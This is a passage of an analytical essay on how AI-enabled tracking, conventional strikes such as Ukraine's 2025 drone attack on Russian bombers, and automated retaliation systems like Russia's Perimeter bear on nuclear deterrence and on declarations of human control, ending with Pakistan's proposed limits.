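Keeping launchers moving as a precaution lowers p, but it puts more nuclear weapons on public roads, and Winter-Levy noted that driving launchers faster makes accidents more likely. It also means rivals can no longer take some comfort from seeing launchers in their garrisons, since a force that is always dispersed looks much the same in peacetime as on the eve of a war.

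A state can also build more weapons, but better tracking makes this expensive. In the example of 100 launchers, 55 survived when p was 0.5. If p rose to 0.9, the state would need about 290 launchers for 55 to survive. The rival would then see an arsenal almost three times as large and might decide that it needed more weapons, better sensors or both. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) warned that American advances could put strong pressure on China to expand its arsenal. China has since done so rapidly, which fits the warning but doesn't prove that fear of American tracking was the reason, since a larger arsenal also brings prestige and bargaining power.

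Cunningham and Fravel also warned that China might instead plan to fire earlier, by adopting launch on warning. The attacker's p and k would then be almost irrelevant, since the missiles would already have left, but false alarms would be more dangerous. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect states to take such high-risk steps if they think artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people) is about to take away their ability to retaliate.

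A state that fears for its deterrent can also change how it uses AI in its own nuclear forces. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states confident in their second strike have little reason to risk automation, while states that doubt theirs are more likely to adopt AI in ways that could escalate a crisis at machine speed. Horowitz admits that there is little evidence yet, because militaries have only begun to add modern AI to their nuclear systems.

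There is reason to think these pressures would rarely lead to nuclear use. *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (Wu 2022) examines whether a conventional war between China and the United States might turn nuclear by accident, including because China feared it would lose its nuclear weapons unless it used them. Wu judged the risk "extremely low", but added that keeping it low would require both countries to exercise self-restraint in their military planning and operations. The human-control declarations do not require that restraint.

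## Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers

Conventional weapons have already destroyed part of a nuclear deterrent. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bombers that can carry nuclear cruise missiles, using small drones launched from trucks inside Russia. Loss wrote in 2019 that no country had ever attacked another's operational nuclear arsenal, which remained true until the war in Ukraine. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) records a probable Ukrainian strike that damaged a Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base in December 2022. The 2025 attack did far more damage.

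### What the drones destroyed

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) prepared for more than a year and a half and sent 117 drones against four air bases, according to its retrospective statement *June 1, 2025*, which lists 41 aircraft as destroyed. *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, which the service published in the week of the attack, lists the same number as hit but describes only most of them as beyond repair.

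Outside estimates of the number destroyed are much lower and roughly agree. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) cites two US officials who thought the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed around 10. Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) cites a senior NATO official who put the number damaged at 40, close to Ukraine's figure, but the number destroyed at only 10 to 13 or more.

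Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, lists the likely losses as seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and one An-12 cargo plane. Kristensen and colleagues found the same 11 bombers in satellite images. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence institute, counted one more Tu-95, according to Reuters' *How Ukraine pulled off an audacious attack deep inside Russia* (2025). The SBU also listed the Tu-160, Russia's other heavy bomber, among the aircraft it hit, but Liang found no evidence that the drones destroyed any. DW reported that Russia's Defence Ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire in two regions and said it had repelled most of the attacks.

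Estimates of the damage range from a tenth to a third of the fleet. Ukraine claimed to have struck 34% of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers, according to Jennings in *Ukraine conflict*. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, cites a Financial Times estimate that about 20% of operationally ready long-range aircraft were destroyed or damaged. German general Christian Freuding estimated that the attack damaged 10% of the long-range bombers, according to StratNews Global.

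These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Russia had between 60 and 73 heavy bombers at the start of 2025, by the estimates Starchak collected, so the seven destroyed were 10% to 12% of them. The percentage rises if one adds damaged aircraft to the losses, or leaves out from the total the many bombers that could not have flown. Zoria (2026), in *More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed*, reports an open-source count that found only 24 of 55 Tu-95s active by December 2026. If the seven lost in 2025 were all in flying condition, Russia lost a larger share of its usable bombers than the 10% figure suggests. It can't replace them quickly, because neither the Tu-95 nor the Tu-22M3 is still in production, and Starchak put Russia's output of new heavy bombers at one a year.

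### Pilots and software

President Volodymyr Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. The SBU described a combination of manual control and AI algorithms, in which some drones that lost their signal switched to a route planned in advance.

It is debatable how much of this counts as AI. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) identifies the navigation software as ArduPilot, an old open-source autopilot popular with hobbyists, which kept the drones on course when their pilots briefly lost contact. Software can follow a stored route without being able to recognise a bomber.

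Some evidence suggests that Ukraine also used target recognition. Ukrainian press reports said that engineers had trained software on Soviet-era bombers in an aviation museum, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Imposing Costs in the Indo-Pacific* refers to "artificial intelligence (AI) targeting software". But the SBU's statement does not specify how many drones relied on such software in their final approach. The evidence supports at most the claim that AI made the attack more reliable. People chose which bases and kinds of aircraft to attack, and they did not need AI to find the bombers, because bombers on a runway are visible in commercial satellite images.

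### Why no human-control declaration applied

The 2022 three-state clause and the Lima affirmation cover only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Operation Spiderweb involved no such decision, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia did not launch any of its own.

The broader texts that came later would not have prohibited the attack either. The General Assembly's December 2025 resolution demands human control of nuclear command systems, so it would not have applied to drone strikes on aircraft. Scott Bessent's rule about human involvement in major military operations would have been relevant, but Ukraine would have met it easily since, by the SBU's account, Zelensky personally supervised the operation.

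A nuclear-armed state could have carried out the same attack, with its president approving the plan and its pilots flying the drones, without breaking any promise about human control. Even if software had selected every bomber to strike, the declarations on nuclear use would not have applied, because the drones carried conventional explosives.

Strategists call this kind of attack non-nuclear counterforce, and bombers are only one possible target. Starchak warned that missile submarines in port and missile systems at known coordinates could be next. A submarine at sea is much harder to find, but a conventional torpedo can sink it once an enemy has found it. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* lists 12 Russian missile submarines with a total of 192 missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate those missiles carry about 704 warheads. Russia would therefore lose,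 on average, 16 missiles and nearly 60 warheads with each submarine sunk, without anyone having used a nuclear weapon.

Mobile missiles are also exposed while in garrison. Kristensen and colleagues found holes in the roofs of shelters at two Russian bases for the Iskander, a short-range missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. They attribute the damage to probable Ukrainian drone strikes in early 2025. A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive will not break through the hardened concrete lid of a missile silo, so an attacker would need much heavier and very accurate conventional missiles.

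Other nuclear powers have noticed the problem. The day after the attack, General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, asked what the United States would do if a country attacked it in the same way, according to Liang. Chinese strategists had been debating how drones might affect the survival of nuclear forces for years before 2025, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

A conventional option could also make an attack on a deterrent easier to order. A president who would never use a nuclear weapon first might still approve a drone strike on a submarine base, particularly in a war already under way. The main restraint would be fear of nuclear retaliation, and that fear depends on how many of the other side's nuclear weapons would survive the attack.

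### The easiest part of a deterrent to hit

The attack missed nearly all of Russia's nuclear deterrent. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, of which 892 are on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and about 200 at bomber bases. Operation Spiderweb hit no strategic missiles or submarines. It probably destroyed no nuclear warheads, because Russian bombers do not normally carry them and Kristensen and colleagues think the 200 are stored at Engels and Ukrainka, two bases where the drones did no damage that day. Missiles in silos and on submarines can launch within minutes, so they matter far more for retaliation than bombers, which crews would first have to arm.

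The bombers were also unusually exposed. Starchak explains that only about a quarter of Russia's hundred or so military airfields have runways long enough for heavy bombers, and only four were suitable as permanent bases. After earlier attacks on Engels, commanders moved some of the aircraft to two of the other bases, where they were parked close together in the open when the drones arrived.

Russia had talked about building shelters since 2022 but had not built any. The New START treaty, still nominally in force in 2025, allowed shelters that did not stop the other side from counting the aircraft. Starchak blames inertia, including an old assumption that nobody would attack nuclear bombers for fear of a nuclear response. A few days before the attack, officials had shown the defence minister a model of a fabric hangar, which would not have stopped a drone.

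Even against such easy targets, the drones had mixed success. Ukraine destroyed about one aircraft for every ten drones it sent. All the confirmed losses were at two bases, Belaya and Olenya, with none at the other two named targets, Dyagilevo and Ivanovo, despite a year and a half of preparation. This was still a very good result for Ukraine, which wanted to destroy as many bombers as it could. It would have been disastrous for an attacker trying to disarm Russia, since failing at half the bases would leave hundreds of warheads for retaliation. The attack therefore shows that conventional weapons can weaken a deterrent, but it is poor evidence that they could remove one.

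A similar attack would be more worrying for a state whose deterrent consists mainly of aircraft, or of a few submarines that spend most of their time in port, because losing the same number of weapons would mean losing a much larger share of its force.

### One bomber, two roles

Russia was using these bombers in a conventional war. The Tu-95 can carry the Kh-101, a conventional cruise missile, or the Kh-102, its nuclear version. Janes describes footage of a drone flying beneath a Kh-101 mounted under a Tu-95's wing, so at least that bomber was armed for a conventional strike. The senior NATO official said the destroyed aircraft were responsible for over 3,000 cruise missiles that hit infrastructure or civilian targets in Ukraine.

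Ukraine also gave this reason at first. In the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) statement *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia’s rear*, the agency's head justified the attack by saying that these aircraft bombed Ukraine almost every night. Zelensky said that Ukraine would not have carried out the strike if Russia had accepted a ceasefire, according to The Kyiv Independent. However, the SBU later called the operation particularly significant because it had destroyed part of Russia's "nuclear triad" of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines.

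Both descriptions are accurate, which makes it difficult to write a rule against such attacks. A pledge to leave nuclear forces alone would have let Russia bomb Ukrainian cities from aircraft that Ukraine could not attack on the ground, and no government at war could be expected to accept that. An exception for forces taking part in conventional fighting would solve Ukraine's problem, but it would also expose every missile unit that holds both nuclear and conventional weapons. In a large conventional war, a nuclear-armed attacker could use the exception as a pretext to destroy these units one after another, leaving its opponent with a much weaker deterrent.

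Russia's efforts to protect its bombers have brought the two roles closer together. Kristensen and colleagues found that most of the Tu-95s had moved to Ukrainka, in the far east of the country, with only one or two at each of the other main bases. The distance protects them from drones launched from Ukraine, which continued to threaten the bases further west. In July 2026 Ukraine said it had destroyed another Tu-95 at Engels (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Ukraine Says SBU Destroyed Tu-95 Bomber 800 km Inside Russia*). But distance gives less protection against drones launched from a truck nearby. Ukrainka is also one of the two bases that probably store nuclear warheads for bombers, so a successful attack on the aircraft there would also be an attack on a nuclear weapons site.

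### Russia's conditions for nuclear use

Russia's published nuclear policy, last updated in 2024, lists five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The third comes closest to describing Operation Spiderweb. It covers an adversary's actions against critically important state or military infrastructure, if disabling that infrastructure "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". According to a commentary in the Russian outlet Pravda.ru, attacks on nuclear-capable aircraft met the published conditions.

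Losing seven Tu-95s probably would not have disrupted Russia's response to a nuclear attack, even though a bomber base is military infrastructure. Starchak judged the loss "not critical" to Russia's readiness to retaliate. The fifth condition mentions drones, but it applies only to a massive launch of aircraft or missiles that cross Russia's border, and these drones took off inside the country. The conditions also permit Russia to use nuclear weapons but do not oblige it to.

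Russia did not treat the attack as a reason for nuclear use. Its Defence Ministry called it terrorism. After a phone call with Vladimir Putin on 4 June, Trump said Putin had told him "very strongly" that Russia would have to respond. Russia continued its conventional missile and drone strikes on Ukraine.

Starchak concluded that attacks of this kind in a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response, because Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. That is a reasonable reading of what happened in 2025, but a nuclear-armed attacker can infer very little from it, because Ukraine could not have followed the raid with a nuclear strike. If American drones had burned the same bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether missiles would follow within minutes, and the damage might have looked like the start of a disarming attack. An American declaration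 that people control nuclear launches would not have helped them judge this, since people could have ordered both the drone raid and a missile strike.

The nuclear consequences may also take years to appear. Starchak expected that Russia might make up for the lost bombers by strengthening its missile or submarine forces. Inspections under New START had stopped by then, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has said it intends to stay within the treaty's limits for now, but Russia and the United States no longer exchange the data that would let the United States check.

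Ukraine claimed responsibility on the day of the attack, so Russia knew whom to blame. Starchak asked how a government could identify the attacker if no one came forward. Chatham House points out that many other states and non-state groups have access to versions of all the technology Ukraine used. A nuclear power that lost submarines in port to unmarked drones might have to decide whether to retaliate, and against whom, before it knew who had sent them.

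## Attacks on command systems and the option of automatic retaliation

Ukraine's drones destroyed aircraft, but an attacker can also leave a rival's nuclear weapons alone and target the people and equipment that direct them. Decapitation is an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. Lesser interference might blind early-warning sensors, corrupt their data, or delay an order until it is too late to matter. Either could prevent a state from launching missiles that are undamaged.

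### Why command systems are tempting targets

The earlier estimate for 100 mobile launchers assumed that the defender would fire every missile that survived. Suppose instead that the launch order gets through with probability c. The expected number of arriving warheads is then:

cN(1 − pk)(1 − m)

In the example where 55 warheads got through, a c of 0.5 halves the average to about 27. But if one order goes to the whole force, the attacker will face either about 55 warheads or none, with equal probability. To get the same even chance of facing none by attacking launchers individually, it would need a 99.3% chance of destroying each one, assuming the outcomes were independent.

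Real command systems have many channels, so an attack would more likely cut off part of a force than all of it. But a few sites serve many weapons. The central command post of Russia's missile forces is in a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow. Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* reports that it is in constant contact with posts where almost 6,000 officers are on duty.

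An attacker could use AI software that sifts images and signals for missile launchers to look for leaders and communication sites as well. In 2014, the US Navy was using as little as 5% of the data its sensors collected (O'Brien 2019, *Whither Skynet?*), so there is plenty of unexamined material to search. AI could also speed up cyber operations. Hays warns that replacing old analogue equipment with digital systems, as the United States is now doing, creates new weaknesses in cyberspace. An attacker could also use AI to produce false data, so that officers see an attack that isn't happening or stop trusting a correct warning.

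Outsiders can't say how well these attacks would work, because governments keep both the weaknesses and the tools secret. A state that has promised human control of its own launches is still free to plan them. Resolution 80/23 does not clearly forbid them either, though Pakistan's proposed ban on targeting NC3 would.

### What is known about Perimeter

Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, a former Communist Party defence official, explains this fear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a collection of interviews made for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995). Most Soviet missiles were out of the Pershings' range, so he thought the only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. His department organised night shifts so that somebody would always be on duty.

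The Soviet Union prepared for an attack on its command system by letting officers retaliate under conditions that the leadership had set in advance. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes how this worked and thinks Russia still uses the same approach. When early warning detected an attack, the leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch order possible but did not itself launch anything. Officers at command posts then waited for that order. If they lost contact with the leadership and had confirmed the attack, for example by detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they could issue the order themselves.

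People often call this arrangement Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, though Perimeter is strictly one of its communication channels. It consists of rockets that broadcast the launch order and its codes as they fly over the missile fields, for 20 to 50 minutes according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Podvig's book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Missiles in silos can launch in response without any action by their crews. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which one of these rockets relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo and flew to Kamchatka.

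The design therefore requires the supreme commander to authorise this kind of retaliation beforehand and somebody in a surviving command post to order it. Witnesses disagree about whether the system could work without the person in the command post.

Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that his team had designed an automatic trigger linked to seismic, light and radiation sensors. Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". But nine months earlier, General Varfolomei Korobushin had told the same project that sensors would set off the command rockets without anyone pushing a button, although the system was switched off except in a crisis. Yet Surikov named Korobushin as the adviser who had persuaded Akhromeyev to reject the design. Blair's account falls between the two, with a small team carrying out some mechanical steps and machines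 doing the rest. Podvig's book supports Surikov's account and says the design was rejected because the automatic sequence might prove impossible to stop.

The argument revived in September 2026, after *The Sunday Times*, Danwatch and the Dossier Center jointly investigated a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. *The Sunday Times* and Danwatch reported that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand, but the Dossier Center's story did not. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) summarises the evidence. Builders had bought about 20,000 tonnes of steel for the site, and a Russian colonel had written that it went on combat duty in 2023. A retired general, V. G. Khalin, wrote in 2026 that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

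Podvig replied that Russia could not reactivate something it had never switched off. He accepts that an automatic mode is possible in principle but says the same was true in the 1980s. An internal Soviet document from that decade contains a complaint that the proposal for an automatic mode was getting too little attention, which shows that the military did not use one then. Even that proposal would have turned the mode on only in a crisis. Podvig was firmer in 2006, when, as The Insider notes, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'".

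In normal practice a person most likely gives the order, but the equipment may be able to work without a human order. It is unknown whether a Russian president would choose the automatic mode in a crisis. Much of the public evidence comes from a small circle of retired insiders, and Podvig's book relies heavily on Blair's research, so the agreement between Podvig and Blair is weaker evidence than it appears.

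Experts also disagree about why Russia enlarged the bunker. In the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Yesina (2026) quotes the American specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried about growing US capabilities, and the Norwegian specialist Tom Røseth, who points to the US use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Podvig sees no sign of paranoia, because any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. These views are compatible, though, since Russia could be taking a routine precaution with the United States in mind.

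### The proposal for an American version

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy to American officers, suggested that the United States might need an automated system of its own. Their article, which Air University has republished as *America Needs a Dead Hand*, argues that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave the president too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Under their scheme, the president would approve responses to various kinds of attack in advance. AI would then detect an attack, pick one of those responses and direct it.

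Under Perimeter, Soviet officers had to wait for confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on their own soil. The American system would act on its own assessment of an incoming threat, so a false alarm could start a war.

AI was one of four options in the article. The others were to build forces that could absorb a surprise attack, to improve surveillance so that the president could strike first, and to place American missiles close enough to an adversary to shorten its decision time too. The American human-in-the-loop policy rules out the AI option as Lowther and McGiffin described it, but it still allows striking first and moving missiles closer, the two options that would most endanger Russian and Chinese forces.

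O'Brien thought that Lowther and McGiffin had exaggerated the threat. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so the president would have more time. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien also doubted that software could cope with a real crisis in which an enemy fed it false data and destroyed its sensors. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that beat everyone at Go, but that program had complete and accurate information about the board.

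In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) answered that critics had attacked a straw man. He argued that the real concern was whether the command system would survive, and that AI need not be perfect to replace people who panic and make mistakes. He also expected AI to improve quickly.

He was right about that, and doubts based on the software of 2019 now carry little weight. O'Brien's point about false data is stronger, because a more capable program can still reach the wrong answer if an enemy controls its input. Engineers also cannot train it on past nuclear wars, as Lowther and McGiffin themselves acknowledged. They conceded, too, that AI might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree".

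### What human control costs a state that fears decapitation

Suppose two rivals have both promised human control of nuclear launch. The weaker one fears that the stronger could kill its leaders and cut its communications within minutes. Automatic retaliation would reduce the incentive to attack, since missiles would launch even if the leaders were dead. But the weaker state's promise forbids this remedy, or at least makes it embarrassing. The stronger state could still carry out the attack without breaking its own promise, provided that people make any decision to use nuclear weapons in it.

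Automation might even lead a rival to show some restraint. Lowther and McGiffin say that once the United States knew about Perimeter, it signalled that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. If so, this was a rare example of the restraint missing from the declarations of 2022 to 2026. But the evidence is thin. The article cites no document for the claim, and the journalist Nicholas Thompson said in an interview published by KPBS (2009) that nobody told George Shultz about Perimeter, although Shultz was secretary of state when it entered service.

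How much the promise disadvantages the weaker state depends on its other options. It can delegate launch authority, allowing officers to order retaliation if the leaders are dead and nuclear weapons have exploded on national territory. Blair wrote that American commanders held such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. The weaker state can also protect its communications or keep spare command posts on the move. O'Brien suggested sending submarines out with a "Letter of Last Resort", sealed orders that the crew opens if the government has been destroyed. British submarines already carry such letters, and Britain evidently considered them compatible with the 2022 promise to maintain human control when it joined.

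The Lima sentence does not rule out delegation, since an officer's decision is still a human one. Perimeter's order from the command post would also satisfy it, but launching missiles without any action by their crews would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 clause, which covers actions critical to "executing" a decision. Russia, which has the best-known system of this kind, has not accepted that clause and so has not had to give anything up.

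A state might lose little by relying on officers to order retaliation. Suppose it has three reserve command posts, any of which can give the order, and each has an independent 50% chance of surviving an attack. If machines at the surviving posts always send the order, the chance that at least one post does so is 87.5%. If officers at each surviving post refuse 10% of the time, it falls to about 83%. Adding a fourth post with equally reluctant officers raises it to about 91%, which is higher than with three automated posts.

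Podvig makes a related point about the bunker in the Urals. If an officer there turns a key whenever a red light comes on, replacing the officer with a wire would change little. On this view, states would give up very little by banning automation, but the ban would also achieve very little, because an officer who never questions the light adds no judgement.

There is some evidence that officers question commands. Podvig cites an episode from a book by Valery Yarynich in which the Soviet missile forces' command centre issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error. An automatic system that received the right codes would probably have carried out the command. But the officers knew that their country was at peace, and they might have been more obedient during a war.

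Delegation is less attractive to some governments than to others. A ruler who fears a coup may not want a dozen officers to have launch codes. A small country whose enemy is next door may have only one or two command posts, within a few minutes' flight of enemy missiles. Delegation also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war. Blair wanted the United States to revoke any authority to launch without explicit permission from civilian leaders.

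Automatic retaliation does not fully remove the fear of decapitation either. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reports an interview in which General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, said that Perimeter had been modernised but warned that Russia would have to plan to strike first if American missiles returned to Europe.

A large nuclear power with submarines and several protected command posts seems to lose little by giving up automatic retaliation. A small state with few alternatives loses more. But even a large power gets no protection for its leaders or communications in return, because its rival's promise to keep launch decisions under human control leaves attacks on them as lawful and effective as before.

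### What other states gain

A promise of human control does benefit a state's rivals, most obviously by lowering the chance of accidental launch. Officers can compare a warning with what they know about the world, as the Soviet divisions did when they ignored the mistaken command. Rivals also have less reason to fear that a software fault, or a military exercise that resembles an attack, will trigger an automatic launch. A commentary in War on the Rocks raises the possibility of a state using an automated system for coercion as well as defence, so ruling one out removes a possible threat.

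Time for judgement is a more complicated benefit, because a system like Perimeter can provide it too. Thompson argued that the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to restrain itself. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait to find out whether a radar had detected missiles or a flock of geese. Notes by Gennady Khromov, a Soviet military-industrial official, support this argument. He wrote that the Soviet Union would order retaliation only after the first nuclear explosions on its territory (Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2019). But Korobushin remembered that the priority was a system able to launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, so Khromov's account may be too reassuring.

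If Thompson is right, a ban on automation could make a mistaken war more likely, because a government that gave up guaranteed retaliation and put nothing in its place might decide to fire at the first warning. Delegation avoids this problem because it gives leaders the same reason to wait and leaves an officer to check whether the attack is real. Human control therefore benefits other states most when the state promising it also has a command system that can survive an attack.

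Declarations on human control help by reducing the chance that a war starts by mistake. If a Russian promise of human control halved the yearly chance of a mistaken Russian launch, Americans would be safer, but a deliberate Russian attack would still destroy as many American silos and command posts.

Human control can help a state's forces survive in one indirect way. In a crisis, a government that feared another state's automatic retaliation system might be tempted to disable it before it could act. A believable promise of human control removes that motive, so it can make an attack on the command system less likely. It does not protect against an attacker with a different motive, such as a president who believes that war is coming anyway and wants as few missiles as possible to receive the launch order.

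## Pakistan's request for limits beyond launch control

Among nuclear-armed states, Pakistan has given the clearest official description of what human-control declarations leave out. In 2025, after the General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI, Pakistan proposed limits on how states launch their own weapons and on what they may do to each other's deterrents.

### A warning about counterforce

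In its submission, Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. It also warns that using AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance can create "a false sense of confidence" in states considering pre-emptive counterforce strikes or attacks on second-strike forces. Human control does not solve this problem, because the person in control may be overconfident.

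Pakistan has good reason to use the word "false" and call the software overrated, because admitting that software could find its missiles would weaken its deterrent. The warning may still be right. If the software works, Pakistan could lose most of its missiles in an Indian attack. If it doesn't, an Indian leader who trusts it might attack anyway, and Pakistan could fire whatever missiles survived.

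### What the three measures would forbid

Pakistan wants the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that works by consensus, to negotiate on these risks. In 2023, it asked the conference to take up military AI. The 2025 submission adds three examples of measures a new working group could pursue.

| Proposed measure | What it would forbid | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| A commitment to keep human control, and not to replace human judgement, in decisions on nuclear use | Letting software decide to launch a state's own nuclear weapons | Using AI to find a rival's launchers or break into its command network |
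| A ban on using AI to manipulate data or target NC3 | Using AI to feed false warnings to a rival's officers or block their launch orders | Using AI to track launchers and submarines; attacking command systems without AI |
| Restraint on deploying and using certain AI capabilities that can initiate pre-emptive strikes | Whatever negotiators put on the list, possibly including software that tracks mobile missiles | Anything off the list, and the development of anything on it |

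The human-control commitment adds little to what other states have already promised. A promise of "not replacing human judgment" might be slightly stricter than a promise to keep human control, since a president who approves a machine's advice without thinking has arguably kept control but given up judgment.

The ban on using AI to target NC3 is fully a restraint pledge, because it would protect other states' systems. Its scope depends on what "target" means. If the word covers only cyberattacks, an air force could still use AI to pick out a command bunker from satellite images and then bomb it. On the more natural reading, the ban also covers choosing the bunker. Neither reading covers attacks made without AI, though this exception will shrink as AI becomes a normal tool for writing software and analysing images.

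Only the restraint on pre-emption could cover the search for missiles and submarines, and it is the vaguest of the three. Capabilities that "initiate" strikes might mean only programs that start an attack by themselves, in which case a state could comply by having an officer give the order. Pakistan's warning about ISR suggests that it also meant software that tempts a leader to attack, but the proposed measure doesn't mention ISR. The measure also wouldn't clearly have prohibited Ukraine's drone attack on Russia's bombers, because people chose the targets and gave the order.

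### Why Pakistan abstained on resolution 80/23

When the General Assembly's First Committee voted on Mexico's text in October 2025, Pakistan abstained on the text as a whole but supported two of its paragraphs, including the disputed one on the technical weaknesses of AI. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, Pakistan's delegate complained that the risks are "not limited to NC3 systems alone". In regions with nuclear weapons, reliance on AI decision aids and fully autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict.

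This partly matches the submission. The delegate did not repeat the warning about counterforce, but gave another reason, which was that the resolution overlooked differences in how much nuclear-armed states publish about their command systems. So Pakistan wanted a text that put more limits on its rivals' conventional forces but required less disclosure from Pakistan itself. These aims are consistent for a state that fears a disarming attack.

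### The fighting of May 2025

Pakistan's concern has a recent cause. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed militants it said Pakistan backed, and Pakistan denied involvement. In May, India attacked targets inside Pakistan. Four days of fighting killed around 70 people, according to Arab News' *UN disarmament panel passes Pakistan-led resolutions on arms control, nuclear security* (2025).

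In *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, Ahmad (2025) said that India had used "dual-capable missiles" and autonomous loitering munitions, and called this the first use of such weapons by one nuclear-armed state against another. A dual-capable missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target. Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025) reports that Pakistan's defence minister had made the same point at the Security Council in September, citing the episode as proof of the dangers of AI.

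The episode is better evidence about conventional attack than about AI. A fast cruise missile need not contain any AI, and neither official explained how autonomous the drones were. On 10 May India struck Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Nothing suggests that India was aiming at the headquarters, but Pakistani officers could see that a conventional missile could reach it. In a later statement to the First Committee, Pakistan asked how "an AI-driven command system" would react to detecting a high-speed missile. A human commander would face much the same problem, since a radar track doesn't show whether a dual-capable missile is carrying a nuclear or conventional warhead.

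India's longer-term programmes add to Pakistan's worry. In 2024 India tested a long-range missile with several warheads and approved a plan for 52 surveillance satellites. Both have an obvious use against China, India's bigger military problem. But satellites used to find launchers in Tibet also pass over Pakistan, which is a much smaller country to search.

### Pakistan's own interest

Pakistan would gain a great deal from its own proposals. It has weaker conventional forces and fewer satellites than India, and it has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, because it relies on them to deter an Indian invasion. India would lose more than Pakistan by giving up AI tracking of mobile launchers. Ahmad accused India of being emboldened by its "perceived military and technological asymmetry" and repeated Pakistan's offer of a Strategic Restraint Regime for the region. By his account,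 the two countries last held formal talks on nuclear and conventional confidence-building in 2012.

He also complained that the major military powers resist arms control that would compromise their advantages, and "only back proposals that would cost them nothing". He did not apply this complaint to declarations on human control, though it fits them well. Pakistan is open to a similar charge, because it favours limits in areas where it is behind and opposes a limit that would keep it behind. In the same speech he rejected a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs, because it would leave existing stocks untouched and so preserve other states' lead.

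Pakistan's self-interest doesn't make its description of the danger wrong. Nearly every arms control proposal favours its sponsor, and the state that fears being disarmed is usually the first to notice that others' promises don't protect it. The limits would also constrain Pakistan, because a ban on AI attacks against NC3 would apply to its own hackers. A cyberattack on Indian command networks is one of the cheaper ways for a weaker state to compensate for its disadvantage.

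In October 2026, Pakistan asked the UN to prevent a regional arms race while pledging to maintain its own necessary defences, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks* (2026). At the Security Council the next month, its envoy again called for human control of nuclear decisions and described current wars as "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting" (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race*, 2026).

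### India's position

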